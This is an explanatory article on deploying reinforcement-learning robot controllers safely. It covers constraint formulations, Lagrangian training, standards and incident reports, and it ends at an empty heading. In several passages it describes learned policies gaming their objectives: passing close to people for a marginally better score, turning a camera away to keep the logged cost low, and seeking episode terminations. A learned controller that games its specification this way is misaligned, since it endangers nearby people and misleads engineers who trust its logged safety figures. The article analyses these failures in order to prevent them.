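# Safe deployment of reinforcement-learning policies in robotics: generalisation and constraint violation

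## Learned robot policies and how they fail in use

Deep reinforcement learning builds robot controllers by trial and error. An engineer writes a function that scores behaviour, a robot (nearly always a simulated one) makes a very large number of attempts, and an algorithm adjusts a neural network so that later attempts score higher. The finished network, called a policy, turns the robot's observations into its next action many times a second. Several makers of four-legged robots have built one into their products.

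A policy that scores well in training can still be unsafe to use. The robot may fall over when a floor, a worn joint or a crowd is unlike anything in its training. It may also do its job well but break a limit on force, speed or distance, because breaking the limit was a quicker way to a good score.

A hypothetical four-legged inspection robot illustrates both problems. It walks at 1.5 m/s through a plant where people work. Its policy makes 50 decisions a second, so the robot covers 3 cm between decisions. Its engineers test it in 10-second runs, each covering 500 decisions and, at full speed, 15 metres.

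### How a policy learns

The state is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including joint angles and speeds, the grip of the floor, and where each person is standing and heading. The robot receives only an observation, which is the part of the state its sensors capture. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, that a camera image can reveal an object's shape but leave its mass or friction uncertain. Similarly, a slippery wet floor can look very much like a dry one.

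The policy computes an action from the observation. For a walking robot, the action is usually a target angle for each joint, which a simple conventional controller then tracks with motor torque. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues at Caltech built their humanoid controller this way in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their policy computes 50 actions a second in ten-second runs, the same timing as the inspection robot.

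After each action the training program issues a reward, a single number. The inspection robot might gain points for every centimetre of progress towards the next gauge and lose some for a fall. One run from a starting state to an end or a time limit is an episode. The algorithm tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the episode's rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

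The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. When a robot makes 50 decisions a second, small changes in $\gamma$ can greatly change the weight given to later penalties. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty for a collision five seconds ahead (250 decisions) has 8 per cent of its full weight; with $\gamma = 0.998$, it has 61 per cent.

During training the policy picks its actions partly at random, which is how it comes across better ones. Policy-gradient training then makes the actions from better-than-expected episodes more likely and those from worse episodes less likely. Write $\theta$ for the network's adjustable numbers, $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ for the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $J$ for the expected return. The algorithm moves $\theta$ in the direction

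$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (G - b_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big]$$

where $b_t$ is a baseline, roughly the return to expect anyway. The baseline usually comes from a value function, which gives the expected return from a state if the robot carries on with its present policy. Nobody knows that function exactly, so the algorithm trains a second network to estimate it, and researchers call the pair an actor–critic method, with the policy as the actor. Mestres and colleagues point out the price. Gradient estimates that lean on a learned value function are less noisy, but generally biased.

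Work on robots often uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or soft actor-critic (SAC). PPO learns from new episodes and clips its objective to keep each update from moving the policy far from the one that produced those episodes. SAC reuses stored experience from older policies and adds a bonus for random actions to sustain exploration.

Nothing in either procedure separates a dangerous action from a merely slow one unless an engineer writes the difference into the numbers.

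### Why training happens in simulation

One real robot would have to walk for 116 days without a break to complete a million ten-second episodes. A computer can simulate thousands of robots in parallel and gather the same amount of experience far sooner.

Training on real robots also breaks hardware, because the policy's actions are close to random early on. Gao and colleagues note that real attempts require equipment, energy and people to supervise and reset the robot, and that a failure can leave the robot in a position from which it cannot continue. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a survey of real-world results, Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024) found very little learning on physical two-legged robots and thought the likely reason was that these robots struggle to get up after a fall.

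The same survey found that the most mature controllers for four-legged walking are built the same way. Engineers train the policy in simulation, mostly with PPO or a close relative, then copy the network to the robot with no further training (zero-shot transfer). The policy is therefore only as good as the simulator. Real motors and the contact between feet and floor behave a little differently from their simulated versions. Because of this sim-to-real gap, engineers randomly vary the simulator's physics during training (domain randomisation).

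### Falling on a new floor, passing too close on an old one

Suppose the inspection robot scores near the maximum in a simulator where every floor has the grip of dry concrete. In the plant, it then walks onto freshly mopped tiles. Its feet slide, the policy makes corrections that work on concrete, and the robot falls. This is a failure to generalise. The generalisation gap is the difference between a policy's results in its training environments and in new ones. In the Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) attributes such failures partly to distribution shift, meaning inputs unlike those in training, and partly to compounding errors. A small mistake puts the robot in a slightly unfamiliar state, where a larger mistake becomes more likely. The policy makes 25 decisions in half a second of sliding, and each can add to the error.

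The robot can also fail on dry concrete, the kind of floor it was trained on. Suppose the next gauge is 12 metres away, and the straight line to it passes 30 cm from a person standing at the halfway point. The reward subtracts one point per decision until the robot arrives. Walking straight takes 8 seconds, or 400 decisions. Leaving about a metre of room adds some 8 cm to the walk, or three decisions. Ignoring the discount, the close pass scores −400 and the wide one −403. The difference is under one per cent, but training still favours the close pass because the reward has no penalty for passing near a person. This is a constraint violation, because the robot does its task well but comes far too near a person. Training on more varied floors or in a perfect simulator would not prevent it.

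The effect appears in experiments. Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid to squat without its base sinking below 0.4 m, and to crawl with its base and head no higher than 0.2 m. Ordinary PPO violated the height limits in both tasks, while a constrained method with the same task objective respected them. In a third task, a drone had to avoid obstacles, some of which moved towards it. The PPO reward included safety penalties this time, but the policy still gave up safety for a higher return, and larger penalties made the training unstable. In the squatting task, a penalty with the right weight did about as well as the constrained method, but the right weight depends heavily on the task and the researchers saw no clear way to pick it in advance. That difficulty is a large part of the reason for counting unsafe behaviour separately and setting a limit on it, a formulation called a constrained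 Markov decision process.

Generalisation failures and constraint violations can occur separately. A robot can slip in an empty corridor without crowding anyone, or brush past people on dry concrete without losing its footing. The two failures also need different tests, because a tester who measures only task success will catch the fall but miss the close pass.

Poor generalisation and constraint violation occur together when a robot breaks, in a new setting, a constraint that held throughout training. Suppose that in simulation the robot never comes within a metre of anyone, and that it starts to brake 1.3 m from a person who steps into its path. Friction limits how quickly it can stop. The shortest possible stopping distance from speed $v$ is $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. On dry concrete with $\mu = 0.6$, this distance is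 19 cm, and the robot halts 1.1 m from the person. On wet tiles with $\mu = 0.1$, it is 1.15 m, and the robot halts 15 cm away, assuming it stays upright. The policy and the limit are the same on both floors, but the engineers had not checked the constraint on wet tiles.

### Where learned controllers run

Learned policies are furthest along in four-legged robots. A 2024 survey by Tang and colleagues graded published work from level 0 (simulation only) to level 5 (commercial products) and judged four-legged walking mature, more so than two-legged walking or flight control. It cites ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics, which by their own reports use reinforcement learning in robots for work such as industrial inspection, last-mile delivery and rescue. These results concern control of the legs. For choosing a path and avoiding collisions, the survey found that most commercial systems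 still relied on classical software, because learned navigation lacked safety, interpretability and generalisation. An inspection robot with a single policy for both walking and steering around people would have been ahead of the products available then. It would not have been as far ahead of research, where one group had used learned control to take a wheeled-legged robot over kilometres of city terrain.

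Humanoids are now reaching customers too, but much less is public about how they are controlled. In late 2025, Figure AI put its Figure 03 into homes for early testing, Unitree began shipping its R1 at 4,900 US dollars, and 1X began selling NEO, according to Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home*, an article by a product-liability lawyer. NEO is only 60 to 70 per cent autonomous, and a remote operator with a headset does the rest. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reported in the summer of 2026 that Agility's robots work at an auto-parts factory, but inside a Plexiglas cage. These reports do not establish that reinforcement learning controls any of these robots. Unitree has at least used the method before. New Atlas' *Unitree H1 is first humanoid to nail a backflip without hydraulics* reported in 2024 that the company trained an earlier humanoid to backflip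 by reinforcement learning in simulation.

Much of the firm evidence on humanoids still comes from laboratories. A group at ETH Zurich taught Unitree's G1 to plan which parts of its body should touch what, and the robot climbed ladders and got up after falls. UA.News' *Swiss researchers have taught a humanoid robot to climb ladders* gives a success rate of 92.5 per cent over eight simulated obstacle courses, against 58.8 per cent for a comparison method. The physical robot appeared only in demonstrations. Tang and colleagues attribute part of the lag in two-legged walking to expensive hardware, and manufacturers have begun to market robots to researchers. Unitree (2026) announced a 150-pound humanoid, the H2 Plus, as a common platform for academic work.

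A learned policy has raced drones at the level of human champions, but Tang and colleagues rated such policies less robust than human pilots and found that most tests of basic flight control took place in rooms without obstacles. One field test put a learned cruise control into 100 vehicles, with manually set thresholds around its commands. Robot arms have mostly used a different method. Agia writes that the most compelling results there have come from imitating human demonstrations on a large scale. An imitation policy can fail on unfamiliar inputs just as a reinforcement-learning policy can, but it is not trained to maximise a reward.

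### Injuries and damage on record

According to Mint, makers of humanoid robots told reporters that they knew of no one whom the robots had seriously hurt or killed. The makers have a strong interest in saying so, and robots kept behind Plexiglas have few chances to hurt anyone, but none of the recent incidents contradicts their claim.

On 21 March 2026 a Unitree robot at a show in Shaanxi, China, spun round with its arms swinging and hit a young boy in the face. On 22 October the company's new H2-X lost part of a leg in a failed side flip. Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026) describes both. Another Chinese robot, in training for a competition, ran into a wall, fell on its back and threw out a shower of sparks, as Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*, reports. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme*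 (2026) covers a humanoid that kicked its own developer during a demonstration, without injuring him, and a shop robot in Saratov, Russia, that made kicking movements towards a customer who had pushed it. There is also a lawsuit. Figure AI's former head of product safety alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door; the company calls his allegations false, according to Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*

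None of the injuries or damage in these accounts can be confidently attributed to a learned policy. In the Saratov case, Adevărul lists ordinary programming, contact sensors and a remote operator as possible causes. The robot in Shaanxi moved towards the audience before it struck the boy, and it may have been playing back a fixed routine or following a remote operator. The H2-X may have flipped under a learned policy, given how Unitree trained its earlier robot, but a leg can also come off because a part is too weak. Attribution is hard even in a simple hypothetical case from Gao and colleagues, in which a gripper closes and misses the cup, and the cause may be a stale position estimate, an unsuitable grasp or late execution. Telling these apart requires evidence from each component, but most of the public evidence is video.

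Ordinary industrial robots, by contrast, have official accident records. In 2019 an American worker who was troubleshooting a laser entered the machine and closed its interlocked door, and the robotic arm struck him or her, rupturing the worker's intestines. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* draws on the federal workplace-safety file and mentions no learned controller. Robots can cause severe injuries without using learned policies. For robots that do use them, there are no figures for the hours spent near people, so the short list of mishaps is weak evidence that they are either safe or dangerous.

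A two-legged robot can injure someone by falling, even when its policy has made no bad decision. An industrial arm normally halts when someone cuts the power, whereas a humanoid can topple, and some now approach 200 pounds. "It can fall over and crush you," the safety engineer Michele Silva told Mint. Neura Robotics says that its 176-pound model will collapse onto itself if it cannot recover its balance. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, reports that Agility's latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner. An expert panel at the International Organization for Standardization is working on the stability problem and expects to publish a standard by mid-2028. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards were lagging behind the technology.

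### From requirement to release

A team that wants to put the inspection robot to work before then has to build its own case for safety. The steps go roughly in this order, though a bad result at any of them sends the team back to an earlier one:

1. Write the safety requirement in a form that someone can check.
2. Train the policy to keep within it.
3. Find the conditions in which the policy stops working.
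4. Move the policy to hardware and check the requirement again there.
5. Decide whether the robot may go on learning, and under what limits.
6. Add a safety filter that can replace a dangerous action at run time.
7. Prove what the mathematics allows, and estimate the remaining failure rate from trials.
8. Release the robot for stated conditions, and watch for change.

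## Writing the safety requirement as a constraint

A training program cannot check an instruction such as "do not hit people", so engineers have to choose something to measure, set a threshold and decide how to count the times the robot crosses it. For the inspection robot, a decision step counts as unsafe if the robot is moving and a person is within one metre. The cost at step $t$, written $c_t$, is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for any other. If the definition did not require the robot to be moving, a stationary robot would incur a cost whenever someone came within a metre of it.

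The total cost of an episode is $C = \sum_t c_t$, which for this robot lies between 0 and 500. Engineers can limit $C$ in several ways, each of which permits different behaviour.

### Penalties and budgets

The simplest method subtracts the cost from the reward, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (r_t - \lambda c_t)\Big]$$

A reward penalty permits any violation that saves more points than the penalty deducts. The robot that could save three decisions by passing 30 cm from a person spends about 64 steps inside the one-metre zone on its straight path. It loses one point per decision, so any penalty weight above 3/64, or about 0.05, makes the wider path score better. But if stacked pallets narrow the aisle, and the robot can only stay a metre clear by taking a ten-second detour, it loses 500 points on the detour. With a weight of about 0.05, it loses only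 about 3 points for the 64 unsafe steps, so it squeezes past the person. Only a weight above 7.8 would prevent this, and a longer detour would need a higher one.

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the training program looks for the highest reward among the policies whose expected cost stays within a safety budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

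Most safe reinforcement learning builds on this formulation, according to *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to test policies whose inner workings the buyer cannot see. The budget is measured in unsafe steps per episode, and it keeps its meaning when someone changes the reward.

But the budget limits only the average cost per episode. If $d$ is 25, the robot can be too close to someone for an average of half a second in each ten-second episode. A policy that is unsafe for all 500 steps in 5 per cent of episodes, and safe throughout the rest, has an expected cost of 0.05 × 500 = 25 and meets the budget. In an eight-hour shift of 2,880 episodes, this robot would be too close to someone from start to finish in about 144 of them, and those could all be episodes in which a worker is kneeling to fix a valve.

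The average also depends on which episodes it includes. If engineers double the training set by adding episodes in empty corridors, the expected cost halves, even though the robot behaves as before around people.

### Limits on probability, on the worst cases and on every step

A chance constraint limits how often an episode contains any violation at all:

$$\Pr(c_t = 0 \text{ for all } t) \ge 1 - \delta$$

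With $\delta$ = 0.01, at least 99 per cent of episodes must be free of unsafe steps. In the other 1 per cent, the robot may be unsafe for one step or for 500. This constraint allows about 29 unsafe episodes in a shift.

The limit must cover the whole episode. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) gives a version that limits the probability of a violation separately at each step. With a 1 per cent probability at each of 500 independent steps, 99.3 per cent of episodes would contain a violation.

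A tail-risk constraint looks at how bad the worst episodes are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - \eta,\, 0)\big] \Big\} \le d$$

At the minimum, $\eta$ is the cost that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes from the rest, and the second term adds the average excess above it. With $\alpha$ = 0.05 and $d$ = 25, the policy that is unsafe throughout 5 per cent of episodes fails badly, because its worst 5 per cent have an average cost of 500. A policy that is unsafe throughout one episode in 400 passes, because its worst 5 per cent also include safe episodes, which lower the average.

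| What the policy does | Mean unsafe steps | Episodes with any violation | Mean of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe for 25 steps in every episode | 25 | 100% | 25 |
| Unsafe for all 500 steps in 5% of episodes | 25 | 5% | 500 |
| Unsafe for all 500 steps in 1 episode in 400 | 1.25 | 0.25% | 25 |
| Unsafe for 1 step in 1% of episodes | 0.01 | 1% | 0.2 |

All four policies meet a CMDP budget of 25. The third and fourth also meet a 1 per cent chance constraint, and all but the second meet the CVaR limit. The third policy meets all three constraints, yet it would still crowd someone for a full ten seconds about seven times a shift.

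None of the four would meet a hard constraint, which must hold at every step. Tomashevskiy writes it as

$$h(s_t, a_t) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } t$$

where $h$ is a function that is positive when action $a_t$ is unacceptable in state $s_t$. He argues that cumulative or probabilistic limits may not be enough in safety-critical settings, where some actions must be ruled out on the spot.

A hard constraint can be impossible to meet. If someone steps out from behind a tank 15 cm in front of the robot, no action will restore a metre of space. The constraint therefore has to concern something the robot controls, such as whether it could still stop in time. Let $D$ be the distance to a person walking towards the robot at speed $w$, and $t_r$ the robot's reaction time. With the braking distance $v^2/(2\mu g)$ from the earlier wet-tiles example, the robot can stop before contact if

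$$h = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g} + w\Big(t_r + \frac{v}{\mu g}\Big) - D \le 0$$

The separation the robot needs is the sum of the distance it covers before it reacts, its braking distance and the distance the person walks before the robot stops. With a reaction time of 0.1 s and a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the robot at full speed needs 0.9 m on dry concrete and 3.9 m on wet tiles. A one-metre threshold is therefore just enough on the dry floor. On the tiles, it would be enough only if the robot detected that the floor was wet and slowed to 0.43 m/s.

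Tomashevskiy also turns a budget into a limit on each step, in the simplest case by dividing the remaining budget by the number of steps left. This works poorly when the cost of a step is either 0 or 1. A budget of 25 over 500 steps allows 0.05 per step at first, so the rule forbids every unsafe step until about 25 steps remain, and then permits all of them. The method therefore needs a graded cost, such as one that rises as the robot gets nearer to a hazard. Tomashevskiy tested his full method, which also adjusts the limits to expected conditions, only on a simulated motorway merge.

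### Getting a probability out of a budget

A chance constraint is often closer to what a safety manager wants, but it is hard to train on. Mestres and colleagues found that the whole-episode version tended to stall learning, possibly because its signal is sparse. An episode with one unsafe step is scored the same as an episode with 500, so the policy gets no credit for reducing 500 unsafe steps to 50.

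They trained on a budget instead, and set it low enough to imply the probability they wanted. The argument rests on the union bound, which states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. Applied to unsafe steps, it gives

$$\Pr(\text{any unsafe step}) \;\le\; \sum_t \Pr(c_t = 1) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]$$

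The last equality holds because the expected value of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. If the robot's expected number of unsafe steps per episode is at most 0.01, the chance of any violation in an episode is therefore at most 1 per cent. If an episode has 500 steps, the average probability that a step is unsafe is then at most 0.00002.

Mestres and colleagues build the allowance into the cost. In the robot's case, a safe step would subtract 0.00002 from the total cost, an unsafe step would add 0.99998, and the expected total would have to be zero or less. One unsafe step uses up the allowance of 50,000 steps, or 100 episodes. In practice they used a smoother version, which subtracts almost nothing at the edge of the safe region and more further inside. This encourages the policy to keep away from the edge.

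A policy can meet the chance constraint and still exceed the converted budget. Suppose that in one episode in 100 the robot walks past somebody 30 cm away, spending 64 steps in the zone, and is otherwise safe. It meets the 1 per cent chance constraint, but its expected cost is 0.64, 64 times the converted budget. To meet that budget, it could make such a pass only once in 6,400 episodes. Violations tend to come in runs because a robot needs time to walk out of a zone it has entered, so the converted budget tends to be stricter than the original requirement. Assigning a cost only to the first unsafe step of an episode would make the expected cost equal to the probability of a violation, but it would also bring back the sparse signal.

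Discounting weakens the guarantee. If the training program discounts costs in the same way as rewards, a policy can look safe by being unsafe only near the end. For an episode of $T$ steps, Mestres and colleagues prove that the chance of a violation is then at most $\delta\kappa$ instead of $\delta$, where

$$\kappa = \frac{1 - \gamma^{T}}{T\,(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{T-1}}$$

For the robot's 500 steps, $\kappa$ is 1.7 when $\gamma$ = 0.998 and 30 when $\gamma$ = 0.99. A budget meant to guarantee 1 per cent would therefore guarantee only 1.7 per cent in the first case and 30 per cent in the second.

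Engineers restore the guarantee by dividing the per-step allowance by $\kappa$, which makes the constraint more conservative. The allowance falls from 0.00002 to about 0.000012 when $\gamma$ = 0.998, and to 0.0000007 when $\gamma$ = 0.99. Leaving the cost undiscounted avoids the problem, but Mestres and colleagues got better results in practice by combining discounting with the smoother cost.

### Where the thresholds come from

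Some limits come from the machine, such as the range each joint can turn through and the torque and speed each motor can sustain without damage. Engineers can read these off the data sheets and usually treat them as hard constraints. Other limits describe what the robot needs to stay upright. When Mestres and colleagues taught their humanoid to walk, they required its base to stay at least 0.67 m high and to tilt no more than 0.35 radians (20 degrees) sideways or 0.5 radians (29 degrees) forwards or backwards. They also required the centre of pressure under its feet to stay inside the area the feet enclose.

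Limits that protect people depend on whether contact is acceptable. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot must slow or stop before it can reach someone, and the limit is a distance like the one calculated above. Under power and force limiting, contact may happen, but its force and pressure must stay below what a human body can tolerate. The consultancy IBF Solutions notes that robots using power and force limiting usually work without safety fences. Separate force and pressure limits apply to quasi-static contact, which clamps a part of the body, and transient contact, a brief knock from which the person can recoil.

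A force limit often becomes a speed limit, because the policy controls the robot's speed but not the force of a collision. In the simplest model, the body acts as a spring of stiffness $k$, and the peak force is $F = v\sqrt{km}$, where $m$ is the reduced mass of the robot and the person. A 50 kg robot and a 75 kg person give $m$ = 30 kg. With a stiffness of 25,000 N/m, a collision at 1.5 m/s peaks at about 1,300 N. If the risk assessment allowed 150 N, the robot could approach at no more than 0.17 m/s. Pressure needs a separate limit, because 150 N may cause no injury through a padded panel but breaks the skin through a sharp bracket.

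### Standards and law

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. ISO (2025) published new editions of Part 1, on the robot itself, and Part 2, on complete robot applications, in February 2025. They incorporate most of ISO/TS 15066, the earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Part 2 has a binding annex on separation distances and an advisory one on contact limits. Part 1 divides robots into two classes for functional safety and adds a test of the maximum force that a Class I robot can exert.

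Both parts avoid the term "collaborative robot" because, as ISO explains, only an application can be developed and validated as collaborative. The same reasoning applies to a learned policy, because a network that is safe on a padded robot moving at 0.2 m/s may not be safe on a robot with a sensor mast moving at 1.5 m/s.

The inspection robot largely falls outside ISO 10218. Part 2 does not cover places the public can enter or the hazards that arise when a robot travels on a mobile platform. The scope of a separate ISO draft for industrial mobile robots excludes machines that must balance actively. ISO/CD 25785-1 covers those machines, with any number of legs, including four. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, at least two stages from publication as a standard. DIN lists a parallel European project, *prEN ISO 25785-1*, which began on 9 January 2026.

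Even when finished, the standard will not fully cover this robot. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for other settings. It also leaves out the hazards of explosive atmospheres, nuclear sites and underground work, where a company might want to send a robot instead of an inspector. Until it is published, a team can borrow distances and contact limits from ISO 10218, but has to justify them for a machine that may fall over when it loses power.

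In the European Union, the law sets general safety requirements and leaves most technical details to standards. Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery replaces a 2006 directive and is meant to deal better with autonomous mobile machines and with learned components that perform safety functions. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's workplace-safety agency, EU-OSHA. Older guides list 14 January, but IBF Solutions notes that a corrigendum changed that date.

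Six categories of machinery will need assessment by an outside body. According to the European Parliament's summary, one category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A safety filter that keeps learning after sale seems to fit that description. A walking policy with frozen weights and a conventional safety filter fits it less clearly, and the manufacturer would need legal advice on whether the requirement applies.

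*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the EU's machinery rules in July 2026. According to the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, machinery makers are now exempt from the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have required a second conformity assessment. The machinery rules must include equivalent requirements by 2 August 2028.

Following a standard is one voluntary way to show compliance. The European edition of ISO 10218-2, published in Slovakia as ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), still maps its clauses to the 2006 directive. A team that plans to sell the robot in 2027 should therefore check which standards the EU has formally linked to the new regulation.

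### How a wrong specification shows

A policy can satisfy its constraint and still hurt someone if the cost doesn't measure the hazard. If the cost measures distance from the centre of the robot's body, a swinging leg can strike a person without raising it. If the cost is computed from the robot's own camera, the policy can lower it by turning the camera away. In both cases the logged cost stays low while people nearby report close calls, so testers need to record distances and contacts independently of the robot.

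A client faces the same problem when a vendor has chosen the cost function. GS and colleagues warn that the vendor may train on a substitute reward that omits some of the client's goals, or ignore strict safety constraints to make performance look better. They propose that the client first run the policy without added noise and score it against the client's own requirements. A policy that fails this check needs no further testing.

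Early termination can also hide violations. Simulators often end an episode when the robot falls or hits something, which stops the cost from accumulating. At 3 cm per step, a robot walking straight at a person enters the one-metre zone about 33 steps before contact, so an episode that ends at contact records only about 33 unsafe steps. A policy that ran into someone in three episodes out of four would average about 25 unsafe steps per episode and meet the budget of 25. A low total cost combined with many short episodes is a warning sign. One remedy is to count all the steps remaining after early termination as unsafe.

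GS and colleagues count an episode as failed if the robot does not finish its task or if the episode's cost exceeds $d$. The episode with the collision fails on both counts, and a robot that avoids all cost by ending the episode at once fails because it has not finished its task. But because the limit applies to each episode separately, a robot that spends exactly 25 steps too close in every episode would never fail on safety.

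Copied budgets are harder to notice because nothing in the training results looks wrong. A budget of 25 is common in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. Episodes there last 1,000 steps, and the cost mostly counts contact with simulated hazards. The same budget allows twice the rate of violations in the inspection robot's 500-step episodes, where a violation involves a person. A team can spot a copied budget by working out how many violations it allows over a shift or a year and checking whether anyone agreed to that number.

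Deriving $\delta$ from the tolerable harm avoids this. Suppose the plant accepts one episode a year with a contact above the force limit. A year of 250 eight-hour shifts contains 720,000 episodes, so $\delta$ is about 0.0000014, and the union bound allows a probability of roughly 0.000000003 per step. At that rate, a training run of a million episodes would contain one or two forbidden contacts, too few for the algorithm to learn much from. Coming within a metre of someone is far less serious and can have a separate, larger budget, since the CMDP can include several constraints.

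## Training a policy to keep within the constraint

PPO and SAC train a policy to increase a single score. To also keep the cost within a budget, a training program has to measure the current policy's cost and use it in the next update. Lagrangian methods use the measured cost to change the score, while constrained policy optimisation and robust safe gradient flow use it to restrict how the network's parameters can change. ATACOM instead uses equations for the robot's motion to restrict its actions.

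### Lagrangian methods

A fixed penalty works badly when nobody knows the right weight in advance. A Lagrangian method starts with a guess and corrects it during training. The weight $\lambda$, now called the Lagrange multiplier, is part of the problem to solve:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] - \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] - d\Big)$$

While the policy exceeds the budget, the last bracket is positive and the minimisation pushes $\lambda$ up. While the policy is under budget, $\lambda$ falls, though never below zero. Researchers also call this primal-dual training, because the program alternates between the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual one). Each round has three steps:

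1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average their total costs to get $\hat C$.
2. Update the policy with PPO or SAC, using the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost.
3. Update the multiplier with a step size $\eta$: $\;\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta(\hat C - d)\big)$

Suppose the multiplier is 0.5, the step size is 0.05, the robot averages 35 unsafe steps per episode and the budget is 25. The new multiplier is 0.5 + 0.05 × (35 − 25) = 1.0. Each unsafe step now loses the robot a whole point instead of half a point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint.

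The method needs little new code. PPO already estimates each action's advantage, or how much more return the action brings than the policy's average from that state. PPO-Lagrangian trains a second value network for the cost and subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage. In the SAC version, which *SGPC* (2026) describes, one network predicts future reward, another predicts future cost, and the policy maximises the first prediction minus $\lambda$ times the second.

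The main difficulty is delay, because the multiplier responds to past episodes and the policy then needs many updates to respond to the multiplier. Suppose that, with $\lambda$ held fixed, the robot's cost would eventually settle at $45 - 20\lambda$. The right multiplier is then 1.0, and the update above reaches it in one step. But if each policy update closes only a fifth of the gap between the present cost and the settled one, the next measured cost is still 33, and the multiplier rises past 1.0.

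| Update | Measured cost | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 33.0 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 26.3 | 1.70 |
| 7 | 20.2 | 1.18 |
| 11 | 24.8 | 0.67 |
| 14 | 27.3 | 0.94 |

The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the budget of 25. By the time the multiplier is back near 1.0, the cost is down to about 20, and the robot is giving up reward to stay further below the budget than it needs to. Then the cost climbs over the budget again. The swings die out in this example, but they last longer when the policy responds more slowly. The policy meets the budget at update 7 but not at update 14, so it is safer to save many policies during training, test each on fresh episodes and pick from those that pass.

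Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised the multiplier update as what control engineers call integral control, which adds up past errors and tends to overshoot. They added a proportional term, which responds to the present excess and disappears when the excess does, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the cost is changing. At update 11 the cost has risen by 1.6 since the previous measurement but is still under budget, so the ordinary rule lowers the multiplier further. A derivative term instead pushes it up before the robot crosses the limit.

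The change reduced the swings, but according to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, these PID versions still oscillate because they respond late and depend on well-chosen settings. Their controller, which comes from a branch of control engineering that deals with disturbances, cut violations by 74 per cent in the best case.

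A policy can also violate its constraint when it learns a new skill faster than the multiplier adjusts. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot with a Lagrangian method. The robot roughly kept to its limit until around update 350, when it learned to run and its constraint cost jumped before the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a very high multiplier is not a good remedy, because a simpler simulated robot trained with a starting value of 1,000 stayed safe but could lose much of its reward.

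If the inspection robot cannot do its job within the budget, the multiplier rises until the robot learns to stand still, because a stationary robot never counts as unsafe. The signs of this failure are a high multiplier and a collapse in reward.

Rare, severe violations cause a different problem, because the program estimates the average cost from a sample of episodes. In the earlier example, where a policy is unsafe throughout 5 per cent of episodes, the true average cost is 25, but the average over a batch of 100 episodes is typically about 11 too high or too low. With a step size of 0.05, this sampling error alone moves the multiplier by about 0.5. A smaller step size would steady the multiplier but add to the delay, so larger batches are the better solution.

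### Ending the episode instead

*CaT* (2024), short for Constraints as Terminations, does not use a multiplier. When the robot breaks a constraint, the training program ends the episode with some probability, and the robot loses the reward it would still have earned. If each of the 64 unsafe steps in a close pass ended the episode with probability 0.1, the robot would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of collecting any reward after the pass. A Solo-12 quadruped trained with PPO and this method learned to cross difficult terrain. The method requires few changes to existing code and no extra computation.

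Ending the episode at a violation works only if the policy earns more by continuing than by stopping. The inspection robot loses one point per decision until it reaches the gauge, so ending early would improve its score, and the policy would learn to seek out violations. The engineers would have to reward progress towards the gauge instead. They would also have to turn the terminations off during testing, because episodes that end early undercount violations.

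### Constrained policy optimisation

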